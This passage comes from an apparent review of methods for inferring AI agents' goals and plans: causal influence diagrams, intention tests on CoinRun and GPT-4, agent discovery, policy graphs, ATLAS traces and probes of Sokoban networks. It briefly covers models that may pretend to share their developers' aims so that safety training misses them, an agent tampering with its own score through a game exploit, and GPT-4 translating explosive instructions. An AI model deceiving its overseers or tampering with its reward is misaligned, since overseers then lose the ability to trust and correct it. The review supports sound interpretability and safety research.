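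Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 3 to Alice, the donation costs her 4, and the newsletter is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, and keeping the money is worth 0. If people would get the help anyway, keeping the money would be worth 3, which is still less than 5. The basic test therefore wrongly implies that Alice did not intend to help. But if any two of the benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 6, and she would have no reason to donate.

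Under the full definition, an outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that pass the test together but would fail if any member were removed. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set, because any two of them pass together. The newsletter does not, because any set that passes with it also passes without it.

The full definition also depends on the circumstances. Suppose a recommender is rewarded for watch time and a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender did not intend that watch time, because the app would have kept running whatever the recommender showed.

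Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. An instrumental control incentive has to meet the same criterion.

### Testing trained systems for intention

To apply this definition, researchers must know the agent's beliefs and utilities, which they rarely do for a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If so, the outcome was one of the system's reasons for acting as it did. The two versions agree when the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility.

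They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on the standard levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so by the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin. Strictly, the experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason, because nobody tested every combination of outcomes. Agents trained on levels with coins in many places did change course when the coin moved, so by the same test they had intended to get it.

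Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

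In another trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but not when the user said "apple" instead. When they also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then moved on, as the definition predicts for an instrumental goal.

One result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make an explosive, because it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive in English. Or it may have recognised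 them all along, and the new sentence changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the original translation may have been intentional.

Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change other things. A sentence about explosives may alter how a language model understands the whole request, whereas an experimenter can move a coin without changing the agent's idea of what coins are. These trials are also only demonstrations, covering a handful of conversations without measuring rates.

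### Finding the agent by experiment

So far, the modeller has decided which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose experiments to check those labels. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different consequences. For example, a profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

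To represent this, the researchers give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. They call the result a mechanised causal graph.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Getting the cheese is worth 1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

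pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. The difference between the two chances is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the better direction switches if either p or q crosses 0.5.

The ordinary diagram is a chain from direction to position to cheese. The mechanised graph adds nodes for the mouse's policy, the iciness p and the cheese distribution q. Suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy. Changing p to 0.25 instead also makes the mouse switch, so the experimenter draws another arrow from the iciness to the policy. The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, because even a clever mouse would go the wrong way if the experimenter moved the cheese in a single trial without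 warning.

One more experiment separates the goal from the means. The experimenter cuts the effects of the mouse's position, perhaps by handing out cheese at random. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Getting cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, so the mouse's response to the cheese distribution can't depend on such effects. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow a terminal edge if it survives this kind of cut and disappears when the decision itself has no effects. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of its mechanism.

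A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still works the same way as before and makes a cold room colder, so by this definition it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing when training ends. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy may not adapt if its environment changes. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes closer to being an agent in its own right, because it changes its behaviour when a prompt describes different circumstances.

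### One diagram for two recommenders

Mechanism nodes also expose a weakness in the solution to the recommender problem. In practice, engineers often train click predictors on records of how past users behaved. If users reacted differently to the posts, those records would be different, and so would the predictor and the policy that training produces. There is then a route from the users' reactions to the policy:

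how users react to posts → how clicks are predicted → policy

Kenton and colleagues argue that such a system can be said to influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way, because it adapts to how its posts change those opinions. The ordinary diagram doesn't show this, because the new route runs only through the mechanism nodes.

Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training it to predict clicks on posts that users see individually. But the same ordinary diagram can represent a system that meets this condition and one that does not. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. Designers using the criterion therefore have to check how each part of the system came about, as well as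 what it is connected to.

### Several agents that act as one

Many AI systems contain more than one decision-maker. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with extending influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Later researchers combined these diagrams with structural causal models.

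A common design in reinforcement learning shows why the number of agents in a diagram matters. The design has two components, a critic and an actor. The critic's objective is to estimate accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's is to pick the action with the highest estimate. The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a plausible diagram of this system treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The criterion then implies that the system has no incentive to influence either, even though the system as a whole works to get reward.

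Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong, because their experiments would identify two agents, and the criterion covers only one. They suggest a simpler diagram that treats the whole system as a single agent whose actions affect the state and, through it, the reward. This diagram gives the expected answer, but they do not explain what justifies merging the two components.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the missing argument. They treat the merged diagram as an abstraction, a simpler model that leaves out detail. An abstraction is valid if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed model, once the interventions and effects are translated into the simpler model's terms. They prove that the single-agent model of the actor and critic is valid in this sense, and that the combined agent maximises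 reward.

They also tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and then tried to predict pollution by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors with those from always predicting the original level of pollution:

| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Error with no change predicted |
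|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, in which voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator, in which one citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two systems, a country behaved much like a single agent with its own preferences. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as an agent made the predictions worse. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism, but it shows that whether a group counts as an agent can be measured, and that the answer depends on how its members make decisions together.

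### Utilities as functions instead of nodes

Jørgensen and colleagues also object to drawing utilities as nodes at all. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, a diagram with a utility node for each would have two variables that both restate the number of bicycles. In a causal model, it should be possible to change how one variable works without changing the others. But these two utilities are connected by logic rather than cause and effect, since both are ways of valuing the same fact.

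Their solution is to keep only facts about the world in the graph and to define a utility as a function that assigns a number to those facts. In the coffee example, "the agent has coffee" stays in the graph, and a separate function assigns it the 10 points it is worth to the agent. People can still read instrumental goals off the diagram in almost the same way, except that the path from the decision now ends at a fact that the utility function depends on.

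The change makes it obvious how easily one can find a utility function that fits. If a function gives every outcome the same value, any behaviour is optimal, so every variable in the graph counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also changes in response to changes elsewhere in the model. This excludes the rock but doesn't identify a single correct utility function for the mouse.

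*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) keeps utility nodes but builds them from a function. It splits the overall value into parts, each of which depends on one variable and that variable's direct effects. An algorithm then draws a node for each part that is not zero. Variables without a utility node may still matter as means to something else. Modellers who find nodes easier to read can therefore keep them, as long as they treat them as a display of the function and not as extra facts about the world.

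### What the diagrams take for granted

Predictions from a causal influence diagram assume that the system is good at getting utility. A weak system may miss an instrumental goal that is obvious from the diagram. Defenders of the method can reply that the assumption becomes more accurate as systems become more capable, and that capable systems are the main concern. Even a correct prediction covers only whether an incentive can exist. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in it.

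A causal diagram can show a system's incentives, but these don't prove what motivates it, even if the system is capable. A diagram of the standard CoinRun levels would have a path from the agent's moves, through the end of the level and the coin, to the reward. In this diagram, the agent is rewarded for getting the coin, and reaching the end is a means of getting it. The trained agent had the skill to finish the levels, but it went to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. The diagram correctly included the end of the level as a possible instrumental goal, but it could not show that the agent would pursue it as a goal in itself.

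The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the mouse diagram left out the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility, and the mouse would seem to want to stand on the right. They accept that the labels are meaningful only relative to a choice of variables. They advise including whatever an agent might use or value, and making sure there is a clear way to measure and change each variable.

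A missing arrow can be more dangerous than a missing variable, because the safety argument depends on certain paths being absent. Everitt and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that a diagram may only approximate reality. They cite a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the program run arbitrary code. A player could in principle use this to change its own score directly, and a diagram of the game as its makers intended it would not show that path.

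The experiments in *Discovering Agents* require researchers to change how each variable works and let the system adapt. This may be easy in software simulations, but it is hard with a large system in public use. The procedure can also miscount agents. For instance, if a robot and a human share exactly the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of most of this work, does not think its value depends on such experiments. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, he wrote that the main aim was to clarify concepts such as incentives and agency, and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant". Researchers still use the diagrams this way. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to define precisely the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

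## Inferring goals and steps from observed behaviour

A causal influence diagram starts from what a system is rewarded for. Outsiders often don't know what that is, and the CoinRun agent shows that a system may learn to pursue something else anyway. Another approach is to watch what the system does and infer the goals and steps that would explain it.

The best argument for inferring goals and steps from behaviour is that the observer needs only a record of situations and actions, not the source code, the reward or the network's activations. The same method therefore applies to a neural network, a BDI agent or a person. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds that auditors who need to see inside a system depend on the goodwill of its developers. A system also affects people through its behaviour, so a description that predicts that behaviour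 is useful even if it doesn't match how the network computes its actions.

People often infer goals and steps from behaviour. If a cleaning robot stops cleaning and drives away, we may guess that its battery is low and it is going to recharge. But this guess may rest on only one or two observations, and we tend to see human motives in machines. The methods below are meant to turn such guesses into hypotheses that researchers can test.

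### Watching and intervening

Records of behaviour can be misleading. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, imagine a delivery robot that has only ever encountered blue crates. A program that learns from its records might conclude that the robot can deliver only blue crates. Their program instead chooses starting situations and has the robot carry out instructions from them in a simulator. It uses the results to work out the preconditions and effects of each action. These preconditions and effects are some of the links in a goal-to-step structure, but they show what the robot can do, not what it is trying to achieve. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the whole situation is visible.

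*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a red agent and a blue agent that always step the same way along a corridor. One leads and the other copies it, but the record looks the same whichever is the leader. The researchers therefore force the red agent to go left. If the blue agent goes right, it is probably the leader. If it goes left, it may be copying, but a blue leader would also go left half the time. If both agents were equally likely to be the leader at first and copying never fails, blue's step to the left raises the probability that red is the leader to two-thirds.

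Even with the right causal model, researchers have to work out which of an action's effects the agent intended. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) argues that this requires another layer on top of the model.

### Is somebody regulating the room?

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, propose such a layer. They call the result a structural final model, where "final" has its old philosophical sense of "concerning an end or purpose". One of their examples is a room with a heater. The weather and the heater both affect the room's temperature, but neither affects the other. Someone collects these records:

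| Weather | Heater | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | Warm |
| Cold | On | Warm |
| Mild | Off | Warm |
| Cold | On | Warm |

If the causal model is complete, the weather and the heater should be statistically independent. But in the records, the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold. A person keeping the room warm would produce this pattern.

An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. An intentional intervention sets it by a rule that depends on what would otherwise have happened to the agent's goal. For the heater, the rule is:

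H* = f(T)

The full model contains two copies of the original model. The untouched copy has the weather W, the heater setting H and the room temperature T as they would have been if nobody had intervened. The actual copy has their actual values, W*, H* and T*. Both copies share the same background conditions, so the weather is the same in each. In the actual copy, the rule f(T) replaces the heater's usual equation.

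Suppose that the heater stays off unless someone turns it on, and that the agent turns it on whenever the room would otherwise be cold. Writing 1 for mild, on or warm and 0 for cold or off, the model gives:

- On a cold day, W = 0 and H = 0, so T = 0. The agent sets H* = 1, and the room is warm.
- On a mild day, W = 1 and H = 0, so T = 1. The agent leaves H* = 0, and the room is warm.

This reproduces the records. The weather and the heater are now connected because the weather affects the untouched temperature, which the agent responds to. Compagno and Zennaro argue that the agent may look out of the window, but only to estimate how cold the room will get, so it is not responding to the weather itself.

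Compagno and Zennaro also simulated 10,000 cases with and without an agent. A statistical test found dependence between the weather and the heater only when the agent was present. But the simulated agent is bad at heating a room. Without the agent, the heater comes on at random half the time. If the day is cold and the heater would have come on by itself, the room would have been warm, so the agent's rule turns the heater off and the room gets cold. According to the simulation's equations, the room is cold a quarter of the time with or without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro do not require agents to be rational, so the detection still counts as a success, but it shows only that something responds to the temperature, not that it controls the temperature well.

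Other explanations could fit the records too. An outdoor sensor wired to the heater would produce the same pattern, as would a hidden cause that affects both the weather readings and the heater. Compagno and Zennaro accept that the causal model may be wrong, and they infer an agent only if the modeller has good reason to trust the model. An experiment could help distinguish a person from an outdoor sensor. If someone warms the room with a second heater, a person who cares about the temperature will turn the first one off, but the sensor will not. A thermostat would also turn it off, so this test cannot distinguish a thermostat from a person. Kenton and colleagues, however, do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent.

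The method can also miss agents. An agent that sets the heater at random doesn't make the setting depend on the weather, although it may change how often the heater is on. An agent that always chooses the setting the heater would have had anyway has no observable effect. Philosophers have discussed a similar case, in which a person lowers an arm at exactly the speed it would fall if it were numb.

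### Why does somebody smoke?

Once researchers know that an agent is acting, they can ask which effects it is trying to bring about. In Compagno and Zennaro's second example, smoking causes pleasure and also deposits tar in the lungs. Researchers cannot tell from records of smokers which effect the smokers want, because smoking tends to produce both.

The solution is to change each effect separately and see whether people still smoke. In the researchers' simulation, fixing the damage at zero doesn't change how often the agent smokes, but fixing the pleasure at zero does. From their equations, the agent smokes about 60% of the time with or without the damage, but never without the pleasure. It therefore smokes for the pleasure, and the damage is a side effect.

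The smoking experiment resembles the test by Ward and colleagues, who guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent still has a reason to act. Both tests break the link between the action and one of its effects. But the smoking experiment reveals any effect that the behaviour depends on, including one that the agent wants to avoid. If people smoked more once cigarettes stopped damaging their lungs, the experiment would pick out lung damage, even though they had been smoking less to avoid it. Ward and colleagues' test avoids this mistake because guaranteeing the damage would not make giving up more attractive.

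When there are several possible goals, the experimenter may have to test every combination of effects. Three effects have 7 combinations and ten have 1,023, so Compagno and Zennaro concede that the procedure does not scale. They suggest using their models to detect language models that interact with software tools, but so far they have tried their own models only on these two simulations, with three variables each.

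### What the agent must know and how fast it must act

Structural final models rest on two assumptions about the agent, one of which is that it knows the true causal graph. This assumption lets researchers treat the effects of the agent's actions as a guide to its aims. An agent that doesn't know the graph may act for a result that its action cannot bring about. For example, someone who flips a dead switch to warm a room has a purpose, but the model has no link from the switch to the temperature because the switch has no effect on it.

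Mistaken beliefs can also make an accident look like a success. In an example Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Representing this requires one graph for what Louis believes and another for the facts, but the assumption of perfect knowledge makes the two graphs the same. Compagno and Zennaro leave mistaken agents to future work.

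The other assumption is that the agent acts much faster than the background conditions change. The two copies of the model share the same weather, which is reasonable if turning on a heater takes only a moment. If the weather could turn mild before the heater came on, the room might already be warm, and the agent's estimate of the temperature without the heater would be out of date. Researchers would then need separate variables and measurements for each point in time. The assumption only has to hold approximately, but an AI agent that trades shares or plays a fast game may not satisfy it.

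### Whether earlier models need loops

Compagno and Zennaro argue that their model avoids a flaw in earlier ones. If the agent's intention is a variable in the heater graph, the heater affects the temperature, the temperature affects the intention, and the intention affects the heater. Standard structural causal models do not allow such loops. Compagno and Zennaro make the same objection to models with decision and utility nodes, citing Ward and colleagues as an example.

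The complaint is correct for the graph they draw, but not for causal influence diagrams. Ward and colleagues define their models as acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to where it started. A diagram of the heater could have these arrows:

- weather → heater (an information link)
- weather → temperature
- heater → temperature
- temperature → comfort (the utility)

No arrow in the graph leads back to the heater. The agent's choice still depends on how the heater affects the temperature, because a good policy takes this into account. But the agent selects its policy outside the graph, so the graph doesn't show this dependence. Kenton and colleagues represent it with mechanism nodes, which can form loops, while the graph of ordinary variables must be acyclic.

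Another advantage of structural final models is that they represent the system without the agent as a separate part, which causal influence diagrams do not. Researchers can test that part by itself and then try different agents and goals on it, without assuming that the agent maximises anything. But this requires a clear idea of what the system would do without the agent. That is easy to say for a room, which has a temperature whether or not anyone adjusts the heater, but not for a game of chess, which cannot continue unless the player moves.

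### Intention-aware policy graphs

When researchers can't run experiments on a system, they can still build an intention-aware policy graph, which needs only records of the system's behaviour and guesses about its goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues developed the method in 2024, and *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) presents a shorter version.

The user first chooses a vocabulary for describing situations, such as whether a cook is holding soup and whether the pot is empty. Situations with the same description count as one state. A program then goes through the records and counts how often each state occurs, how often the agent takes each action there, and which state follows. The counts give three probabilities:

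- P(s), the probability of finding the agent in state s
- P(a | s), the probability that it takes action a in state s
- P(s′ | a, s), the probability that state s′ comes next

The result is a graph with states as nodes and actions as links. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state.

A desire, in this method, is a user's hypothesis about the agent. It consists of a set of states and an action that the agent might want to take in them. For the cleaning robot, the states could be those in which its battery is low and it is next to the charging port, and the action would be docking. The agent's intention in a given state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire. Written as I(s), it satisfies this equation wherever the agent cannot fulfil the desire immediately:

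I(s) = Σ P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s) × I(s′)

The sum covers every action and every state that might follow. If the agent can fulfil the desire immediately in state s, I(s) is the probability that it does so plus the same sum over its other actions.

If the robot docks 90% of the time when its battery is low and it is next to the port, and otherwise runs out of power, its intention to dock there is 0.9. If it reaches the port from the doorway 80% of the time and otherwise gets stuck, its intention in the doorway is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The program calculates these numbers by working backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire.

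The user also sets a commitment threshold, below which the program ignores an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the program finds in both places that the robot intends to dock. With a threshold of 0.8, it finds this only next to the port. With a lower threshold, the program can explain more of the behaviour, but more of its explanations are wrong.

### Asking "what?", "how?" and "why?"

The program uses the graph to answer three questions:

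- **What does the agent intend to do in this state?** The program lists every desire whose intention meets the threshold.
- **How will it do that?** The program moves to whichever possible next state has the highest intention, and repeats this until the agent can fulfil the desire. This gives the best case. Another version picks next states at random, according to their probabilities, and so includes failures.
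- **Why did it take this action?** The program compares the intention before the action with the average intention afterwards. If the action raises it, the program gives the desire as the reason. An action that lowers the average may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the program can also report the chance of an increase.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. The cooks have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and take it to a serving counter. They were mostly neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they earned points only for serving soup. The researchers recorded 1,500 games and hypothesised three kinds of desire: to put an onion in an empty pot, to add onions to a pot that already had some, and to serve soup.

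In one common state, a cook is standing in front of a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hands, and its partner is a network trained to imitate human players. The cook's intention to serve soup is 0.505, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program reports that the cook intends to serve soup. Its answer to why the cook would collect the soup is that doing so raises the intention by 0.08. For how the cook will serve it, the program lists four steps, collect the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. On this path, the intention rises to 0.82, then 0.89, then 1.

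The initial figure is low because the partner, which is close to the dishes, often picks one up when there is no soup to collect and then stops cooking. In 49.5% of cases, the first cook gives up on serving the soup and leaves it to the partner.

### How much of the behaviour the graphs explain

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score each graph on interpretability and reliability. Interpretability is the share of time in which the agent has at least one intention above the threshold. Reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the program has attributed it. With a threshold of 0.5, the best result was for a cook in a kitchen where the two players had to pass things over a counter. The cook had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%.

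In a smaller kitchen, cooks that specialised in serving had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed to be idle for most of the game. A cook that acted at random also scored high for reliability there, but only in rare states from which random moves happened to fulfil a desire. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states, so a high reliability score means little without the score for how often a cook has an intention.

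Neither score measures whether people understand the explanations. Both are calculated from the graph, so they are only as reliable as its description of the agent. The researchers checked that description by having a program play the game using the graph's probabilities. For the cook with the best scores, the program earned about 20 points fewer than the original's 395. Another cook in the same kitchen normally earned 108 points, but the program earned none when it used that cook's graph. Adding what the partner was holding to the descriptions did not help, but adding the partner's position restored the full score.

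A graph can predict most actions well and still miss the important ones. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent at a traffic light that is usually red or yellow and rarely green. The agent always goes on green, always turns left on yellow and does various other things on red. A graph that merges yellow and green into one state predicts the agent's next action better, on average, than one that merges yellow and red. But it hides that the agent always goes on green, which is the only action that earns it a reward. Checking the graph against hypothesised desires is meant to catch this.

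A person has to supply the desires, so the program cannot report a goal that nobody has thought of. In an example from *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), a car braked when, according to the graph, the best way to move into the right-hand lane was to accelerate and steer right. The closest thing to an explanation was that braking slightly raised its intention to move into the left-hand lane. The car may have braked for a reason that was not on the list of desires, such as keeping its distance from another vehicle. The researchers plan to add more desires.

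A deeper problem is that "intention" here means only the probability that something will happen. Suppose someone gives the program two hypotheses about the coffee agent: that it wants to make coffee, and that it wants to make noise. Running the coffee machine does both, so the two desires have the same states and action, and the program assigns them the same intention in every state. It would also classify lung damage as something smokers intend. Separating goals from side effects requires an intervention or an assumption about what the agent values.

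The records also limit the answers because the graph contains nothing about what would have followed an action the agent never took in a given state. A user can ask why the agent did one thing and why it would have done another, and compare the answers, only if the records include both actions.

### ATLAS

Records of language agents are harder to summarise, because the actions are commands or text and seldom repeat exactly. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, have a language model write the vocabulary. Their method has three steps:

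1. **Collect trajectories.** The agent attempts the same task several times, 20 in their tests.
2. **Simplify them.** A language model proposes categories for the actions and results, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step with a pair, such as "looked for information" and "found something useful".
3. **Learn a model.** An algorithm called Alergia arranges the labelled runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as they are identical. It then merges points in the tree if what follows them is similar, and turns the counts into probabilities.

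The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one to another. Because Alergia compares what happens after each state, it can keep two states separate even if they have the same label. For example, a coding agent whose tests fail might fix the code after the first failure but give up after the third. A single state for "ran tests, tests failed" would combine these two situations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a simpler method. It groups similar steps into states such as "plan" or "tool result", then tests statistically whether a Markov chain fits the data.

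Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried ATLAS on a language agent that looks for security weaknesses, using 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines. The chains were too big to read easily, so the researchers cut them down. They reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success. They reduced another from 41 to 7 by keeping the most probable moves, removing states that could not lead to success, and merging groups of states that formed loops. But merging can hide important steps, and in the second chain a step that was important for success ended up inside a merged group.

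The chains contain useful information about how to do the tasks. Ministral-14b, a small language model, succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts by itself and in 23 of 60 when a program used the chains to suggest each next step. The program also discouraged the model from repeating itself, so the chains may not account for all of the improvement.

ATLAS provides much less information about why the agent took each step. In one task, after finding everything it needed, the agent finished immediately in only 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they do not know exactly why. The agent could have been cautious, or it might not have recognised what it had found. The chain has no variables for goals or beliefs that could help to decide between these explanations. The researchers themselves added the label "success" to the final step of each successful run.

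The arrows in a seven-state chain that ends in success mean "was followed by", not "was done in order to", so the chain is not a goal tree, though it looks much like one. If the agent always begins by looking around, looking around will be on every path to success, even if the agent could have succeeded without it. Researchers would have to prevent the step, or give the agent its result in advance, to see whether it mattered. A label such as "found something useful" comes from the model that labelled the records, so it does not establish the agent's purpose, and the agent may have seen the result differently. The researchers plan to test whether the chains help people understand agents, but have not yet done so.

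Some of the structure may come from outside the agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applies a related method to twelve public datasets. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a single state diagram perfectly fitted the records of four language models. The researchers conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts seem to shape the structure more than the language model does. If a booking tool requires a customer number, every agent will look up the number first, whatever its goals.

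### Separating goals from beliefs

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) puts goals and beliefs back into the model as separate variables. Its simulated agents prefer some kinds of places to others and may believe that certain places are closed. Each agent picks a kind of place, then a place of that kind that it thinks is open, and then takes a nearly shortest route there. The causal graph is acyclic:

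preferences → kind of place → goal → route

beliefs → goal

A model with separate variables for an agent's preferences and beliefs can represent two explanations for the same walk. If the agent passes a nearby café on its way to a more distant one, it may prefer the second café or believe that the first is closed. Researchers can change the preferences or the beliefs separately and see how the predicted goal changes.

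They trained their system on the simulator's record of each agent's preferences, beliefs and goals, and they do not claim that it could have worked these out from the routes alone. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its choices in new environments. Nobody has a record of true goals to train on for a language model in public use.

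## Reading goals and steps from the network's internals

Researchers can establish that a system took a step because of a goal only by examining its mechanism, since a record of behaviour shows only which steps followed which. For example, two coding agents might always run the tests before they finish a task. The first represents the finished task and works out that passing the tests will help, while the second learned from its training examples that tests come next. Their records may be identical, but a representation of the finished task helps to cause the first agent's decision and plays no part in the second's. If a researcher overwrites that representation, only the first agent will change what it does.

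Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 for goals by changing its prompts. Intervening on the model's activations can be narrower, because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

Safety is another reason to look inside a model. Barez and colleagues point out that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, so safety training and adversarial testing may miss a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They add that it is unclear whether current methods of looking inside are good enough to catch such a model either.

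### A network that plays Sokoban

One of the most detailed accounts of a plan inside a trained network comes from studies of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

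The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, so it carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each move to the next. It learned by trial and error from rewards, and nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure, but it still behaves as if it plans. For example, its solve rate rises by 4.7% if researchers show it the opening position ten times before it moves.

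Good rules of thumb could produce such behaviour without any plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for one with probes. Their probes answered two questions about every square on the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
- Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction?

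Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network must have already computed much of the answer. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They watched the arrows change while the network was computing. In one level, the network began planning an obvious route, dropped it because it was impossible, and formed a longer one. They also wrote new plans into the activations, and the agent carried them out. In pictures of the arrows, the plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, but the probes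 could not show how the network produced the arrows.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the internals of another network of the same design. Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. They could read most of the plan directly from these channels, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Fifty-nine channels, which the researchers call path channels, hold parts of the planned paths of the boxes or the agent. Most of the other 37 hold the next move, the positions of targets, or nothing the researchers could interpret.

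The network fills in the path channels with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of learned weights that computes a square's new value from the current values on and around it. Suppose that a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 5. To get the box there, the agent has to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Somewhat simplified, the plan forms like this:

1. Kernels that read the board put high values in the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
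2. A forward kernel extends the path from the box. A push from square 1 would put the box on square 2, so the kernel raises the value there.
3. A backward kernel extends the path from the target. A push from square 4 requires the box to be on square 4, and a push from square 3 would put it there, so the kernel raises the value at square 3. The two halves now meet.

The backward half resembles means–ends analysis, in which an unmet precondition becomes the next subgoal. But GPS recorded which goal each subgoal came from, whereas in this network the link between a step and its purpose is a set of learned weights between neighbouring squares.

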